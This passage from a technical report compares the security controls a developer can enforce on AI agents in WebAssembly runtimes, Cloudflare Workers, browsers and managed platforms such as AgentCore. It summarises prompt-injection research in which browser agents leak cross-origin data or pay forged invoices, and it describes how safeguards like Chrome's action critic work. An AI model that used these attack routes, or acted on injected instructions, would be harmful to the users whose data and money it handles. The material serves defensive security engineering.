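IronClaw is an open-source personal assistant written in Rust that runs tools in WebAssembly. In version 0.4.0, a tool receives six functions, which let it write a log message, read the time, read a workspace file, make a web request, call another tool, and check whether a named secret exists. It has no function for writing a file or starting a program. For a web request, the harness checks the address against approved hosts and paths, adds the credential, and scans the response for leaked secrets before passing it to the tool. The web request function acts as a credential broker, so the tool never holds the key.

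Pirch and colleagues tested a later version of IronClaw, 0.24.0, against 16 attacks and counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three attempts. Seven succeeded, five failed and four did not apply. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw, the widely used agent whose concept IronClaw reimplements. IronClaw blocked attempts to change its program code, list environment variables and collect credentials from the user's home folder, as a sandbox without general file access should.

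A tool sandbox seems unable to prevent most of the seven successful attacks. One user could read or change information that another had given the agent, because the agent does not isolate users from each other. Attackers could also change IronClaw's configuration, tamper with its logs and make it fetch an arbitrary web address, even though its WebAssembly tools have a list of approved addresses. IronClaw's maintainers would have to fix these weaknesses in the harness, since a better WebAssembly engine would not help.

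IronClaw's WebAssembly sandbox also covers only some of its tools, so anyone evaluating it has to find out which ones. IronClaw can connect to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside tools, but Pirch and colleagues note that those tools do not run in its WebAssembly runtime. IronClaw runs shell commands in Docker containers.

The demonstration in Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025) has a similar gap. It connects Wassette to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with its own tools for fetching web pages. Wassette's policy doesn't apply to those tools, so the user has to switch them off by hand to ensure that requests go through the sandboxed tool.

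Wassette denies access by default, and in the demonstration the user confirms each new tool and host. But the model can call the tools that grant file, network and environment-variable permissions. Microsoft writes that users may occasionally need to prompt the model with "please fix the permission errors". This is tolerable when a person reads every request, but an unattended invoice agent could read a hostile email and then request access to a new host. A client that approves tool calls automatically would probably allow the request. The developer can avoid this by setting the policy from Wassette's command line and hiding the granting tools from the model. The environment-variable permission also needs care, because using it for the payments key would put the key inside the sandbox.

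To adopt Wassette, developers must rewrite existing MCP servers as WebAssembly components. Microsoft also says the project is in early development and not ready for production.

### Loading generated code on Cloudflare Workers

On Workers, tens of thousands of customers can share one operating system process, and each has a separate heap for its JavaScript objects. Varda, Pai and Gupta write in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* that an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory, while a container takes hundreds of milliseconds and hundreds of megabytes. They argue that the startup time and memory use of containers tempt developers to reuse one for several tasks, which weakens security.

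Cloudflare surrounds each shared process with a second sandbox, built from the same namespaces and seccomp filters that bubblewrap and Codex use. It applies them after the runtime has loaded, so it can give the process an empty file system and block every file-related system call. An ordinary container can't do this because it has to start its program from disk. Cloudflare also groups customers by trust, so a free account never shares a process with a large corporate one. Customers cannot adjust the sandbox or the grouping.

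Developers have more control over code that they load at run time. According to Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers*, one Worker can start another and supply its code when it does. The invoice agent's harness could be the parent and run each piece of generated code in a child. The parent passes in data and bindings, which are objects that let the child call a particular service. This gives a developer who rents the platform some of an embedder's power, but the parent can only pass on access that Cloudflare offers.

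The `globalOutbound` setting controls all other network access. If the developer sets it to null, every web request and direct connection from the child fails. The developer can instead set it to a gateway, which is their own code that receives each request first. Cloudflare's *Egress control* shows a gateway adding a token that the child never holds, and suggests using one to restrict destinations or log requests. If the developer omits the setting, the child inherits the parent's network access, which usually means the whole public internet, so Wassette has the safer default. On Workers, the invoice agent would still appear to work normally if that one line of configuration were missing.

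The parent can load a new child for each task or reuse one by name. Reuse is faster, but an isolate that stays in memory may keep data from an earlier call, as a Lambda environment can. At Cloudflare's listed prices, loading a new child for each of 10,000 invoices a month would cost only $18 beyond the 1,000 children included in the plan, plus any extra charges for processor time and requests.

### When an imported function is too powerful

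When a developer grants capabilities one at a time, code can use only the functions the developer has granted, and a reviewer can read the complete list. This is an advantage over a full operating system, where the developer has to find every dangerous file and service. But it depends on each function doing something limited, which isn't true of a function that can send any web request.

Suppose the generated code can import only one function, which sends requests to the payments service. That service is on the list of approved destinations, and the gateway adds the key. If the code has taken a stranger's bank account from a forged invoice, the request will pay the stranger even though the code has only one import.

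The developer could make the gateway inspect requests, but Varda and colleagues consider this hard to do well because the gateway has to interpret every call in full, and any header or parameter may change what the call means. They find it easier to write a wrapper containing only the operations the agent needs. For the invoice agent, the wrapper could be a function that accepts only an invoice number. The harness would then look up the supplier, take the bank account from the company's own records, compare the amount with the purchase order and check that nobody had already paid the bill. Since the function has no parameter for a bank account, the generated code cannot supply the stranger's account.

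Narrow functions can also be unsafe in combination. If the agent receives a second function for updating suppliers' details, a forged letter announcing a new bank account could lead it to change the record and then pay the bill to that account. In IronClaw, a tool with permission to use the function for calling other tools can use any that the developer has made available to it. If one of those runs shell commands, the first tool's short import list makes it look more restricted than it is.

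An imported function also runs outside the sandbox, with the harness's authority, so a mistake in its checks may be as serious as a flaw in the runtime. The developer has to write and test those checks, which seems worthwhile for payments. For an assistant that uses dozens of services, many developers will probably settle for a general web request function and a list of allowed hosts, which protects about as well as a container behind a proxy.

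### Timing attacks between tenants

An import list cannot protect customers who share a process from Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit the way processors guess which instructions come next and run them early. The processor discards the results of a wrong guess, but traces remain in its cache. A program that can measure small differences in time can use those traces to infer data it is not allowed to read. The defences in operating systems and virtual machine software work between processes or between virtual machines, so they do not protect isolates in the same process from each other.

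This is why Workers has no precise timers. The clock that a Worker can read stops while its code runs. Cloudflare also monitors processor statistics and moves suspicious Workers into separate processes. In *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, Schwarzl and Pedersen report research from 2024 and early 2025 in which they carried out a remote timing attack on Cloudflare's production network. They placed a secret in one Worker they controlled and read it from another, at up to 12 bits a second with over 99% accuracy. At that rate, reading a 256-bit key would take about 21 seconds. An earlier attack, at 120 bits an hour, would have taken more than two hours. Cloudflare's security documentation is therefore out of date where it states that the company, with help from leading experts, could not develop a remote timing attack that works in production.

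Cloudflare's detector failed to stop the attack because it isolated a Worker only after an invocation had ended, which was too late for long-running invocations, and because it mistook the attack for ordinary network activity. Cloudflare has since improved the detector and adopted a V8 feature that removes many raw memory addresses from the heap. Since September 2025, it has also used memory protection keys, a processor feature that blocks one isolate's access to another's heap. Schwarzl and Pedersen say these changes stop the attack they demonstrated, but warn that neither the V8 feature nor the protection keys fully solve Spectre. They found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness in the previous three years.

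Customers could not have detected or repaired this weakness. They can only limit what a leak would expose. This matters more with generated code, because a Dynamic Worker usually runs on the same machine as its parent, often in the same thread. If a gateway in the parent holds the payments key, the key may therefore be in the same process as generated code influenced by a stranger's email. Keeping the key in a broker outside Workers and giving the gateway only short-lived tokens would reduce the damage from a leak. Lambda's single-customer microVMs are a stronger boundary.

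### Losing processes, shells and native packages

Neither a WebAssembly module nor an isolate can start another program, so the invoice agent would have no shell, no Git and no command-line tool for converting PDF files. Packages that contain machine code work only if someone has compiled them to WebAssembly, which rules out many Python libraries. Dynamic Workers support Python, but it starts much more slowly than JavaScript, and Cloudflare strongly recommends JavaScript for one-off generated code. Switching to JavaScript is a small inconvenience if the agent only has to add up the amounts in an emailed bill. A scanned bill needs text recognition, so the developer would have to find a library compiled to WebAssembly, call an outside service or use a container.

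Hosts can restore some of these functions as imports. Cloudflare's file package for Dynamic Workers, @cloudflare/shell, lets generated code read, write, search and replace files that Cloudflare keeps in a database and object storage. Despite its name, it cannot run programs. If one write in a batch fails, the package reverses the earlier ones.

Security monitors in the kernel are also much less useful. On the developer's own server, a monitor would attribute all activity to the runtime's process rather than to the module that caused it. On Workers, the developer cannot install one. Logging calls to the imported functions is a good alternative for monitoring outside effects, since every permitted action passes through one of these functions and the generated code cannot alter the log. The log does not show what the code did with the data in its own memory.

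These losses help explain why most agent sandboxes don't use a WebAssembly or V8 runtime. Only two of the 22 that Prasakis compares do, and neither offers an interactive shell. Prasakis compiled the list with a focus on coding agents, which depend on shells, so it probably understates the use of isolates for other work. Helix's *Cloudflare Dynamic Worker Workspace* describes an isolate-based workspace for agents and recommends it for quick, disposable JavaScript. The workspace can run a script but has no files or shell, and Helix offers a separate container workspace for agents that need more. Cloudflare also sells containers alongside its isolates.

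A developer can sensibly use isolates for calculations and containers for commands. But if the model can choose between them, hostile instructions can lead it to use the container, so the developer has to restrict the container's files, network access and credentials as carefully as if the isolate did not exist.

### The invoice agent on the five controls

The table scores what the developer can enforce on the code the agent generates. It assumes that the code doesn't need a shell and that no other tool bypasses the sandbox.

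| Control | WebAssembly runtime that the developer embeds | Dynamic Worker on Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| File access | Strong: only the folders that the developer grants | Strong: no files unless the developer supplies a binding |
| Network destinations | Strong: no access until the developer grants it | Strong if the developer sets `globalOutbound`; otherwise usually open to the whole internet |
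| Credentials | Strong if an imported function adds the key outside the module | Good: a gateway adds the key, but may hold it in the same process as the generated code |
| Approval of actions | Strong with a narrow payment function, weak with a general web request function | Same |
| Logging and stopping | Good: a record of every imported call, and the power to halt the module | Partial: records from gateways and bindings, and time limits, but no view of the host |

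On Workers, Cloudflare's library for running model-written code stops each run after 30 seconds by default, which is too short to wait for a manager's approval. The payment function should queue the request and return immediately, leaving the harness to pay the bill after approval. Cloudflare's standard logging delivers a child's console output and errors only after a request has finished, so a developer who wants to notice duplicate payments as they happen has to record payments in the payment function itself.

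## What can a developer enforce when the agent runs in a web browser?

A developer can also run the invoice agent's generated code in a web page, where the browser on the user's computer executes it. The page's author can set strict rules for code inside the page. Other agents operate the browser itself, opening supplier portals, reading bills and clicking buttons. Some are extensions, which are add-on programs that the user installs. An extension's developer has fewer reliable controls, because the extension works with whatever accounts the user has logged in to. Others are built in by the browser's vendor, and outside developers can change almost nothing in them.

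### Running generated code inside a page

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) explains that browser security rests on two boundaries. The browser's sandbox keeps web pages away from the user's computer, and the same-origin policy keeps websites away from each other's data. An origin is the combination of scheme (http or https), host name and port in a page's address. The rest of the address doesn't count, so a supplier portal's invoice list and payment form usually share an origin. When a script tries to read data, the browser compares the script's origin with the data's and blocks the read if they differ.

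The browser's same-origin policy usually lets a script send a simple request to another site, but the script can't read the reply unless that site allows it. Code that has just read a confidential bill could therefore send the amounts to a stranger.

If the harness ran generated JavaScript in its own page, the code would have that page's origin and could read everything the page shows or stores. The developer can instead put the code in an iframe, a page embedded in another page, and add the `sandbox` attribute. By default, this attribute blocks scripts, forms and pop-ups and gives the frame an origin that matches no other. The developer then adds `allow-scripts` to let the code run. The frame can exchange messages with the surrounding page but cannot read its content, cookies or storage. Adding `allow-same-origin` as well is a serious mistake if the frame's content comes from the page's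 own origin, because the code could then access the page and remove the `sandbox` attribute.

To limit network requests, the page's author needs a content security policy, because the `sandbox` attribute does not limit them. The policy is a list of rules, usually sent with the page in an HTTP header, and its `connect-src` rule lists the addresses that scripts may contact. The harness has to contact its own server, so the frame needs a stricter policy than the page around it. For the invoice agent, the frame's policy could forbid all connections, and the page would pass the text of a bill to the frame and get the amounts back.

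Code could also leak data by loading a new address that contains the data in its own frame. The `frame-src` rule on the surrounding page limits which addresses the frame can load. Browsers have not consistently applied these policies to WebRTC, an interface for direct connections between computers, so the developer should test it separately.

Code in the frame can read a file on the computer only if the user selects it and the page passes it in.

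### Python and Node.js in a browser tab

Pyodide is the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. Its file system is in memory and disappears when the page reloads, unless the developer connects it to the browser's storage. It runs many packages written purely in Python and includes compiled versions of others, such as NumPy. WebAssembly confines a module to the functions it imports, but Pyodide's imports let Python code call the page's JavaScript functions through a module called `js`, including those that send network requests. The developer therefore still needs the sandboxed frame. The frame's content security policy must permit WebAssembly and, unless the developer hosts Pyodide's packages, the server that supplies them.

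StackBlitz's WebContainers run Node.js, the usual environment for JavaScript outside browsers, inside a browser tab. They provide a virtual file system, a shell and package installation. These supply some of what an isolate lacks, but only for programs written in JavaScript or compiled to WebAssembly. Requests to other websites still pass through the browser and follow its rules.

All these rules protect the user from the generated code. They leave the deployer unprotected from the user, who can open the browser's developer tools and change the page. The developer's server should therefore hold the payments key and check that a bank account matches the supplier's record.

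### Acting across sites with the user's logins

Browser extensions and built-in agents can operate a supplier's portal, which code in a sandboxed frame cannot do. This ability is also their main security problem. A browser treats every site as a possible attacker of the others, but an agent has to read one site and act on another, often using the user's own sessions. After a login, a site usually stores a cookie that the browser attaches to later requests, so the portal can't easily distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's. If a hostile message in webmail causes the agent to pay a stranger through the portal, the same-origin policy does not apply, because no script from the mail site accessed the portal.

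Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browser agents in January and February 2026. Four could read content that a page had embedded from another origin: Chrome with Gemini, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode. On Atlas, the researchers stole data across origins, both from an embedded frame and from the page around it. They found the conditions for the same attack in the other three but did not produce a working prompt injection, though they had not tried hard to develop one. They argue that in products like these, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Firefox's AI mode was much safer, but it gave the model only the text of the outer page and could not act on websites.

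*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) measured how often such leaks happen. In each run, the agent first did a task involving private information on one site, such as a bank, then visited another, such as Reddit, where an attacker had planted instructions to post that information. Atlas leaked the exact data in 99 of 150 runs. This rate is approximate because the pages were imitations of real sites and Atlas got only three runs for each pair of sites. BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent, also leaked data without any attacker. When one site embedded a page from another and the user asked for a written summary, the agent copied the embedded data into the outer site every time. The researchers saw no leaks when the agent visited two attack-free sites one after the other.

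Wang and colleagues also built a defence into BrowserOS. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin and carries the labels over to text the model generates. The user has to approve before the agent writes labelled data to a different origin. Leaks in the benchmark fell to zero, and tasks took about 2% to 6% longer. But an invoice agent moves data between origins all day, so users would get approval requests for nearly every bill and would probably start approving them without reading. A developer who doesn't control the browser also can't add this defence.

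### Extension permissions

The developer of a Chrome extension declares in a manifest file which browser functions and sites the extension needs. Chrome warns the user about the more powerful permissions at installation, and the user can later restrict the extension to certain sites. Before publication, the Chrome Web Store reviews the package with automated tools and, in some cases, human reviewers. The store's policies require developers to request the narrowest permissions that their features need. They also forbid an extension from downloading new program logic after review, with exceptions that include Chrome's debugger interface.

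A general browser agent needs broad permissions. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, Chrome may ask the user to let the extension read and change all data on all websites, use the page debugger, read the browsing history of every signed-in device, manage downloads, and communicate with programs on the computer. Store reviewers can examine the extension's capabilities, but they can't check in advance how the agent will use them, because the model chooses its actions after installation.

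A browser extension can be powerful. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked it to, Claude for Chrome ran its own JavaScript both in a page and in a frame from another origin, which none of the other agents they tested did. It also read passwords that the page displayed as dots. For this reason, the researchers particularly caution users against it.

Chrome's site permissions cover a whole host and ignore the path in the address. If the invoice list and the payment form are on the same host, the permission that lets an agent read a bill also lets it fill in and submit the form. The agents' own permission prompts are no more precise. Codex asks the user before it interacts with each new host, and the user can allow it for one conversation or permanently. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a similar permanent grant and warns that Claude may then take unintended actions anywhere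 on the site. Even with this grant, Claude asks before downloading a file or entering sensitive information.

Company administrators can set more detailed rules. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* lists separate settings for each origin, covering access, uploads, downloads and debugging, and employees cannot override them. An administrator could let the agent download bills from a portal while blocking all uploads to it, though none of the listed settings identifies a payment.

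A developer who writes the extension can also use Chrome to block requests by address and method, and limit the rule to particular tabs. If the portal uses a separate address for payments, the extension can block payment requests in the agent's tab regardless of what the model decides. This fails if the portal uses a single address for reading and paying, and it may stop working when the supplier redesigns the site. ceLLMate, the research system that restricts web requests instead of clicks, enforces policies that the websites provide. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that website developers have to write these policies and that the policies must be correct.

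A more dependable solution is to give the agent its own account on the portal, with permission to view bills but not to pay them. The portal's server then rejects any payment the agent attempts. This only works if the browser holds no other login to the portal, so the agent needs a separate browser profile. Anthropic also recommends a separate profile to keep Claude away from sensitive accounts.

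### Google's safeguards in Chrome

Google's auto browse agent is part of Chrome. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which reviews each action the main model proposes and vetoes those that don't serve the user's request. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so an attacker can't use a page to send it instructions directly. This should stop an agent that was asked to read a bill from forwarding the user's email. It would help less if the user asked the agent to pay a bill and the invoice was forged, because the payment would match the request.

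Google also limits which origins the agent can use during a task. The design has one list of origins the agent may read and another of origins where it may also click and type. If an embedded frame's origin is on neither list, the model never receives the frame's content. Parker notes that the first version tracked only the second list. This may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found several weeks later that Gemini could still read frames from other origins.

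Some of Chrome's confirmations follow fixed rules. The user has to approve before the agent visits a site on Google's list of sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a stored password, which the model cannot access. Confirmation is less certain for purchases. Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before one, but *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) says that Chrome requires human approval for financial transactions. Neither source gives test results, so outsiders can't tell how often the agent fails to pause.

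### OpenAI's move from Atlas to the desktop app

OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025 and scheduled it to close on 9 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*). Its functions moved to a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app and a separate cloud browser on OpenAI's servers. The attack results for Atlas therefore describe a discontinued product and don't show whether its successor is safer.

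According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the browser keeps its own state, so logging in to a portal in Chrome does not log the agent in. Users can therefore decide which accounts the agent can access. ChatGPT asks the user before it interacts with a website and again before purchases, deletions and messages. It also asks immediately before sending sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the site or the task.

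### Anthropic's test figures

Claude in Chrome is an extension, but Anthropic's safeguards for it resemble those of the built-in agents. Probes scan web content for hidden instructions, and a classifier compares each proposed action with the user's request. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks on its Opus 4.5 model succeeded 1.4% of the time with its improved safeguards. The automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment.

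Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) reports a harder test that used attacks from professional security testers. Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 failed 16.7% of the time in this test. The two tests used different attacks and grading methods, so this result does not mean the safeguards had become worse. The first test was too easy to show how they would fare against a more skilled attacker.

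On the harder test, attacks succeeded against the newer Opus 5 in 3.8% of cases without extra safeguards and in none with the probes and classifier. With those safeguards, attacks succeeded against Fable 5 in 0.3% of cases, all in low-severity scenarios. These rates count only attacks that reached the model. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives a rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8, but on a different internal test. The improvement is large, but attackers can keep trying new methods, and Anthropic says the risk is not zero.

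Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about payments. The permissions guide prohibits purchases and financial transactions in every mode, which would let the invoice agent collect bills but not pay them. The safety page doesn't list purchases as prohibited, and it makes the user responsible for any that Claude makes. The safeguards Anthropic describes are mostly training and classifiers, so the ban probably depends on a model recognising a payment. A deployer that never wants the agent to pay should still use a view-only account.

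### What website owners and outside developers can configure

An outside developer cannot change Google's critic, Anthropic's classifiers or the rules that make ChatGPT ask for confirmation. But company administrators can limit Claude to approved sites, and Anthropic applies the same list to its extension and to the browser built into Claude Cowork. Chrome Enterprise Premium, Google's paid security service for companies, applies its data-leak prevention rules to agents as well as employees.

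Website owners can provide tools for agents through WebMCP, a proposed web standard. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes these tools as functions that ChatGPT can call instead of clicking through a page. A supplier's portal could provide one tool that returns the status of an invoice and another that makes payments and, like the narrow payment function for isolates, accepts only an invoice number. But ChatGPT can still click through the page, so the portal's server must apply the same checks to its payment form as to the payment tool. OpenAI warns that site tools may also expose functions that the page did not previously offer.

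The site's owner can use a content security policy to stop other sites from embedding its pages, which prevents one form of the attack that Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated. The owner can also require a code from the user's phone for each payment. This works with any browser agent, as long as the agent can't read the code in the user's email or messages.

### Scoring the browser agent on the five controls

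The table scores what an outside developer can enforce. The first column assumes a sandboxed frame with a strict content security policy, and the other two assume the agent uses the user's normal account on the portal.

| Control | Generated code in a page | Developer's own extension | Vendor's browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| File access | Strong: only files that the page passes in | Good: no direct access to local files unless the user turns it on | Weak: the vendor, user and administrator set the rules |
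| Network destinations | Good: the policy lists them, but WebRTC needs a separate test | Partial: the developer can block addresses, but an allowed site is open to every action | Weak: site lists belong to the user and administrator |
| Credentials | Strong if the payments key stays on the server | Weak: the agent acts through the user's sessions | Weak: same, even where the model never receives the password |
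| Approval of actions | Strong if the server checks each payment | Partial: request rules work only where payments have their own address | Weak: the vendor decides when the agent must ask |
| Logging and stopping | Partial: the server records its own requests, and the page can remove the frame | Partial: the extension can keep a log and stop, but the user can remove it | Weak: the vendor decides what to record, and the user can stop the task |

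Vendors' logs are mainly for the person at the computer. Chrome shows each step in a work log, and its browsing history marks pages that the agent opened in the background. OpenAI does not keep a separate, complete record of what its Chrome extension does. It keeps only the parts that enter the conversation, such as page text and screenshots. To investigate a wrong payment, the deployer would probably also need the portal's records, which may show only that the user's account made the payment.

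## What does a managed agent platform decide for the developer?

Outside developers can change very little in a browser vendor's agent. Managed agent platforms sell to developers and offer them many more settings. The host runs the harness, the execution environment or both, and chooses the default value for each setting. Some defaults are strict, while others give a new agent access to the whole internet. The host also operates some controls that developers cannot change.

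### One session on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AgentCore Runtime is AWS's hosting service for agents. According to AWS's *Host agent or tools with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime*, it works with any model and any agent framework, so the developer of the invoice agent can write the harness and package it as a container image. AWS saves each combination of image and settings as a version that nobody can edit, and callers reach the agent through an endpoint that points to one version. The default endpoint always moves to the newest version, so a mistaken network setting reaches new sessions at once unless the developer sends real work through a separate endpoint.

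According to AWS's *microVMs*, a session starts when the developer's application sends the agent a request, usually with a session identifier. AgentCore checks the caller's AWS credentials or a token from the company's identity provider. It then creates a microVM for that session, with its own processor, memory and file system, and starts the container inside.

By default, the container initialises from scratch each time. With a newer option, V2, AWS starts the agent once, takes a snapshot when the agent first reports that it is healthy, and restores that snapshot for each new instance. Every instance would then contain anything the harness loaded during startup, such as a list of approved suppliers. A developer who chooses V2 should probably load secrets and data that changes after the restore.

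The harness now calls the model, receives Python and runs it in the same microVM. Code that needs an AWS service gets temporary keys for the agent's role from a metadata service inside the microVM, much like Cloud Run's. For outside services, AgentCore Identity stores keys and tokens and lets the agent act for a particular user or as itself. AWS says this keeps credentials out of agent code and logs. But the agent still retrieves tokens while it runs, so a payments token may pass through the microVM's memory, where the generated Python might reach it.

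The session becomes idle once the agent has replied. AWS terminates the microVM after 15 idle minutes or eight hours in total, and clears its memory. A later request with the same session identifier gets a new microVM, which has the old files only if the developer has set up persistent storage. If a manager doesn't review a large payment until the next morning, the session will be gone, so the developer has to store pending payments elsewhere.

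### What AWS leaves open inside the microVM

The microVM separates sessions from each other, but AWS enforces much less inside it. File permissions on persistent storage have no effect, as the supplier list example showed. Any code can also get the role's keys from the metadata service, so, as on Cloud Run, cleaning the environment variables does not protect them.

AgentCore also does not record which user a session belongs to. A software firm that runs the invoice agent for many client companies has to keep that record itself and check it on every request. If its application accepts any session identifier a caller sends, one client could continue another's session. The microVM boundary would not prevent this, because the request would go to the microVM assigned to that session regardless of who sent it. AWS lets applications pass a user's name to the agent in a request header but does not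 verify it, and recommends signed tokens instead for production use.

AWS places a platform server in each microVM to manage the session's life cycle and storage and to provide shell access. The server listens on localhost, the address that programs use to reach services on their own machine. Code that gains access to it can disrupt the session or open a shell, but cannot affect other sessions. AWS makes the developer responsible for anything that touches this server and advises checking whether the agent's network tools can reach localhost. This advice works for a web request tool because the developer controls its code and can restrict it. It is harder to apply to Python that the model writes, although such code can already run commands, so a shell adds less to what it can do.

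People with access to the AWS account are another risk. AgentCore has functions that run a command or open an interactive shell in a live session, with access to the session's files and secrets. AWS warns that not everyone who may use an agent should be able to use these functions. AWS's command-line tool generates access policies that are too broad for production. AWS also advises giving the agent's role no more rights than the people who can call the agent have. Otherwise, a clerk who cannot approve payments might get the invoice agent to make one.

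The developer can add checks outside the microVM by placing AWS's gateway in front of the agent. The gateway controls who may call the agent and can screen requests and responses, if the developer blocks direct calls to the agent. A payment that the Python code sends straight to the payments service would not pass through the gateway.

AWS also offers a managed harness for developers who do not want to write their own. It runs on the same microVMs and adds no security layer between the caller and the machine.

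### AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compared

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google always run the harness on their managed services. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced the newest of these services on 10 September, a public beta that gives developers the harness behind Codex. Google's Managed Agents API, part of its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, uses the harness from its Antigravity products (Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform overview*). The table gives the main settings.

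| | AWS AgentCore Runtime | Claude Managed Agents | OpenAI Agents API | Google Managed Agents API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the harness | Developer, or AWS as an option | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
| What isolates code | A microVM for each session | A Linux container for each session, with gVisor | A Linux sandbox for each session | A Linux sandbox for each agent |
| Network settings | Public access, or a private network with firewall rules | Open, or a list of hosts | Open, closed, or a list of up to 100 hosts | Closed until the developer lists domains |
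| Where secrets sit | Role keys in the microVM, other keys in AgentCore Identity | In a vault outside the sandbox | In a vault outside the sandbox | Wherever the developer puts them |
| Who can approve a tool call | Whoever the developer's harness asks | The developer's application, or an automatic check | The developer's application, for functions it runs itself | No approval setting in Google's overview |
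| Logs | Records of API calls and commands, plus optional network logs | Event history, console viewer, traces | Event stream, saved items, traces | Monitoring and audit logs of the wider platform |
| Ways to stop | Stop the session, or wait for a time limit | Interrupt the agent | Cancel the current turn or delete the session | Delete the agent |

Microsoft's Foundry agent service also lets developers end a session. According to Microsoft's *Delete a session*, the function returns the same success code whether it deleted the session or the session never existed. A developer who mistypes the identifier while trying to stop a runaway agent would therefore get a success code. The table leaves Foundry out because *Delete a session* covers only deletion.

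The security company Pluto Security examined Anthropic's platform and reports that code in the sandbox runs as root without a seccomp filter. This is deliberate because gVisor is the security boundary, so the container's own restrictions matter less. OpenAI's announcement says that its sandbox uses the same infrastructure as Codex and ChatGPT, but the announcement does not name the isolation technology.

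Where the harness runs matters as much as the kind of sandbox. With Anthropic and OpenAI, the harness runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in, so the invoice agent's Python cannot rewrite it. On AgentCore, the harness and the Python share one microVM unless the developer separates them. Lambda functions have the same weakness.

### Network lists and their gaps

Default network access can depend on how the developer creates the agent, even with one provider. Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference* says that environments created through the API have unrestricted networking, while those created through Claude Studio have limited networking. Google's Agent Platform blocks all connections until the developer supplies a list, although an asterisk in that list opens every domain (Google Cloud's *Create and manage agents*). Managed agents in Google's Gemini API have open access by default (*Gemini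 Managed Agents* developer guide). Both Google services offer the same base agent, so moving a prototype from one to the other may add or remove a network limit even if the agent stays the same.

OpenAI leaves outgoing network access open unless the developer closes it or starts from a saved template with a stricter rule. A session can narrow its template's network rule but not widen it. A company could therefore give its developers a template that permits only the payments service, and no session based on it could connect to anything else.

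Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists contain host names without paths, so they have the same limit as Wassette's example policy. The lists can also be incomplete. Pluto Security found that Anthropic added six hosts to each customer's list, including an outside error-reporting service. On OpenAI's platform, connections to MCP tool servers can start from OpenAI's service rather than from the sandbox, so the agent can contact servers that aren't on the sandbox's list.

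Using some features can also require a developer to loosen the list of allowed sites. Tool servers that run inside OpenAI's sandbox currently require unrestricted network access. On Anthropic's platform, limited networking also applies to the web search and fetch tools, which run on Anthropic's servers. If the developer lists a supplier's website so that the agent can read it with those tools, code in the sandbox can reach the site too.

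Customers with stricter needs can sometimes use their own network controls. AgentCore can connect agents to a private network with firewall rules, and Google Cloud's *Configure VPC Service Controls and Private Service Connect with sandboxes* explains how to send a sandbox's outgoing traffic through the customer's network.

### Keeping the payments key out of the sandbox

Anthropic and OpenAI both operate a credential broker for the developer. The developer stores the payments key in a vault, and the sandbox receives a placeholder in an environment variable, so code that prints the variable gets only the placeholder. When the Python code sends a request to an approved host, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key.

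Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* lists several cases where using a placeholder for the key fails. Some services require each request to be signed with the key, and the code cannot compute a valid signature from a placeholder. Other services exchange the key for a session token, which arrives in the sandbox unprotected. By default, Anthropic's proxy replaces placeholders in both the headers and the body of a request. Anthropic recommends limiting replacement to the headers where the service allows it, because agents often build the body from the content they are working on. OpenAI tells developers to put the placeholder in a header and to keep signing keys in their own application.

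Like a gateway on Workers, the proxy protects the key from theft but would still add the key to a request to pay a forged invoice.

On Google's Agent Platform, the developer has to provide credentials and limit their permissions. Google Cloud warns that the agent may use any credential it can access to complete its task. Google has built a proxy that adds credentials outside the sandbox, but documents it for the Gemini API's version, which has the more open network.

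### Who can approve a payment

According to Anthropic's *Permission policies*, the developer can set each tool to run without approval, wait for approval, or go through an automatic check on Anthropic's servers. The built-in tools, including the one that runs shell commands, run without approval by default, while tools from MCP servers wait for it. A session normally waits indefinitely for an answer, which suits a manager who approves payments once a day.

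The automatic check runs calls it rates as safe, blocks those it rates as high-risk and requests approval for the rest. The developer's application cannot override a block. The check also takes the user's request into account, and it treats every user message the application sends as part of that request. If the application pastes an emailed invoice into a user message, the check will treat a stranger's text as what the user wants. Having the agent fetch the invoice with a tool is safer, because the check does not take instructions from tool results.

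OpenAI documents no setting in its Agents API that requires approval before an agent acts. It lists two situations in which a session waits for the developer's application, and neither is an approval. The settings for MCP servers in OpenAI's *Agents* include a list of permitted tools but no field for approval, and a developer who leaves the list empty permits every tool on the server. However, developers who run the agent loop themselves with OpenAI's Agents SDK can pause it before a sensitive action, and Mint Security, a security company, reports that ChatGPT's workspace agents have approvals for actions that change data. A team that moves from the SDK to the managed service would have to replace the SDK's pause function.

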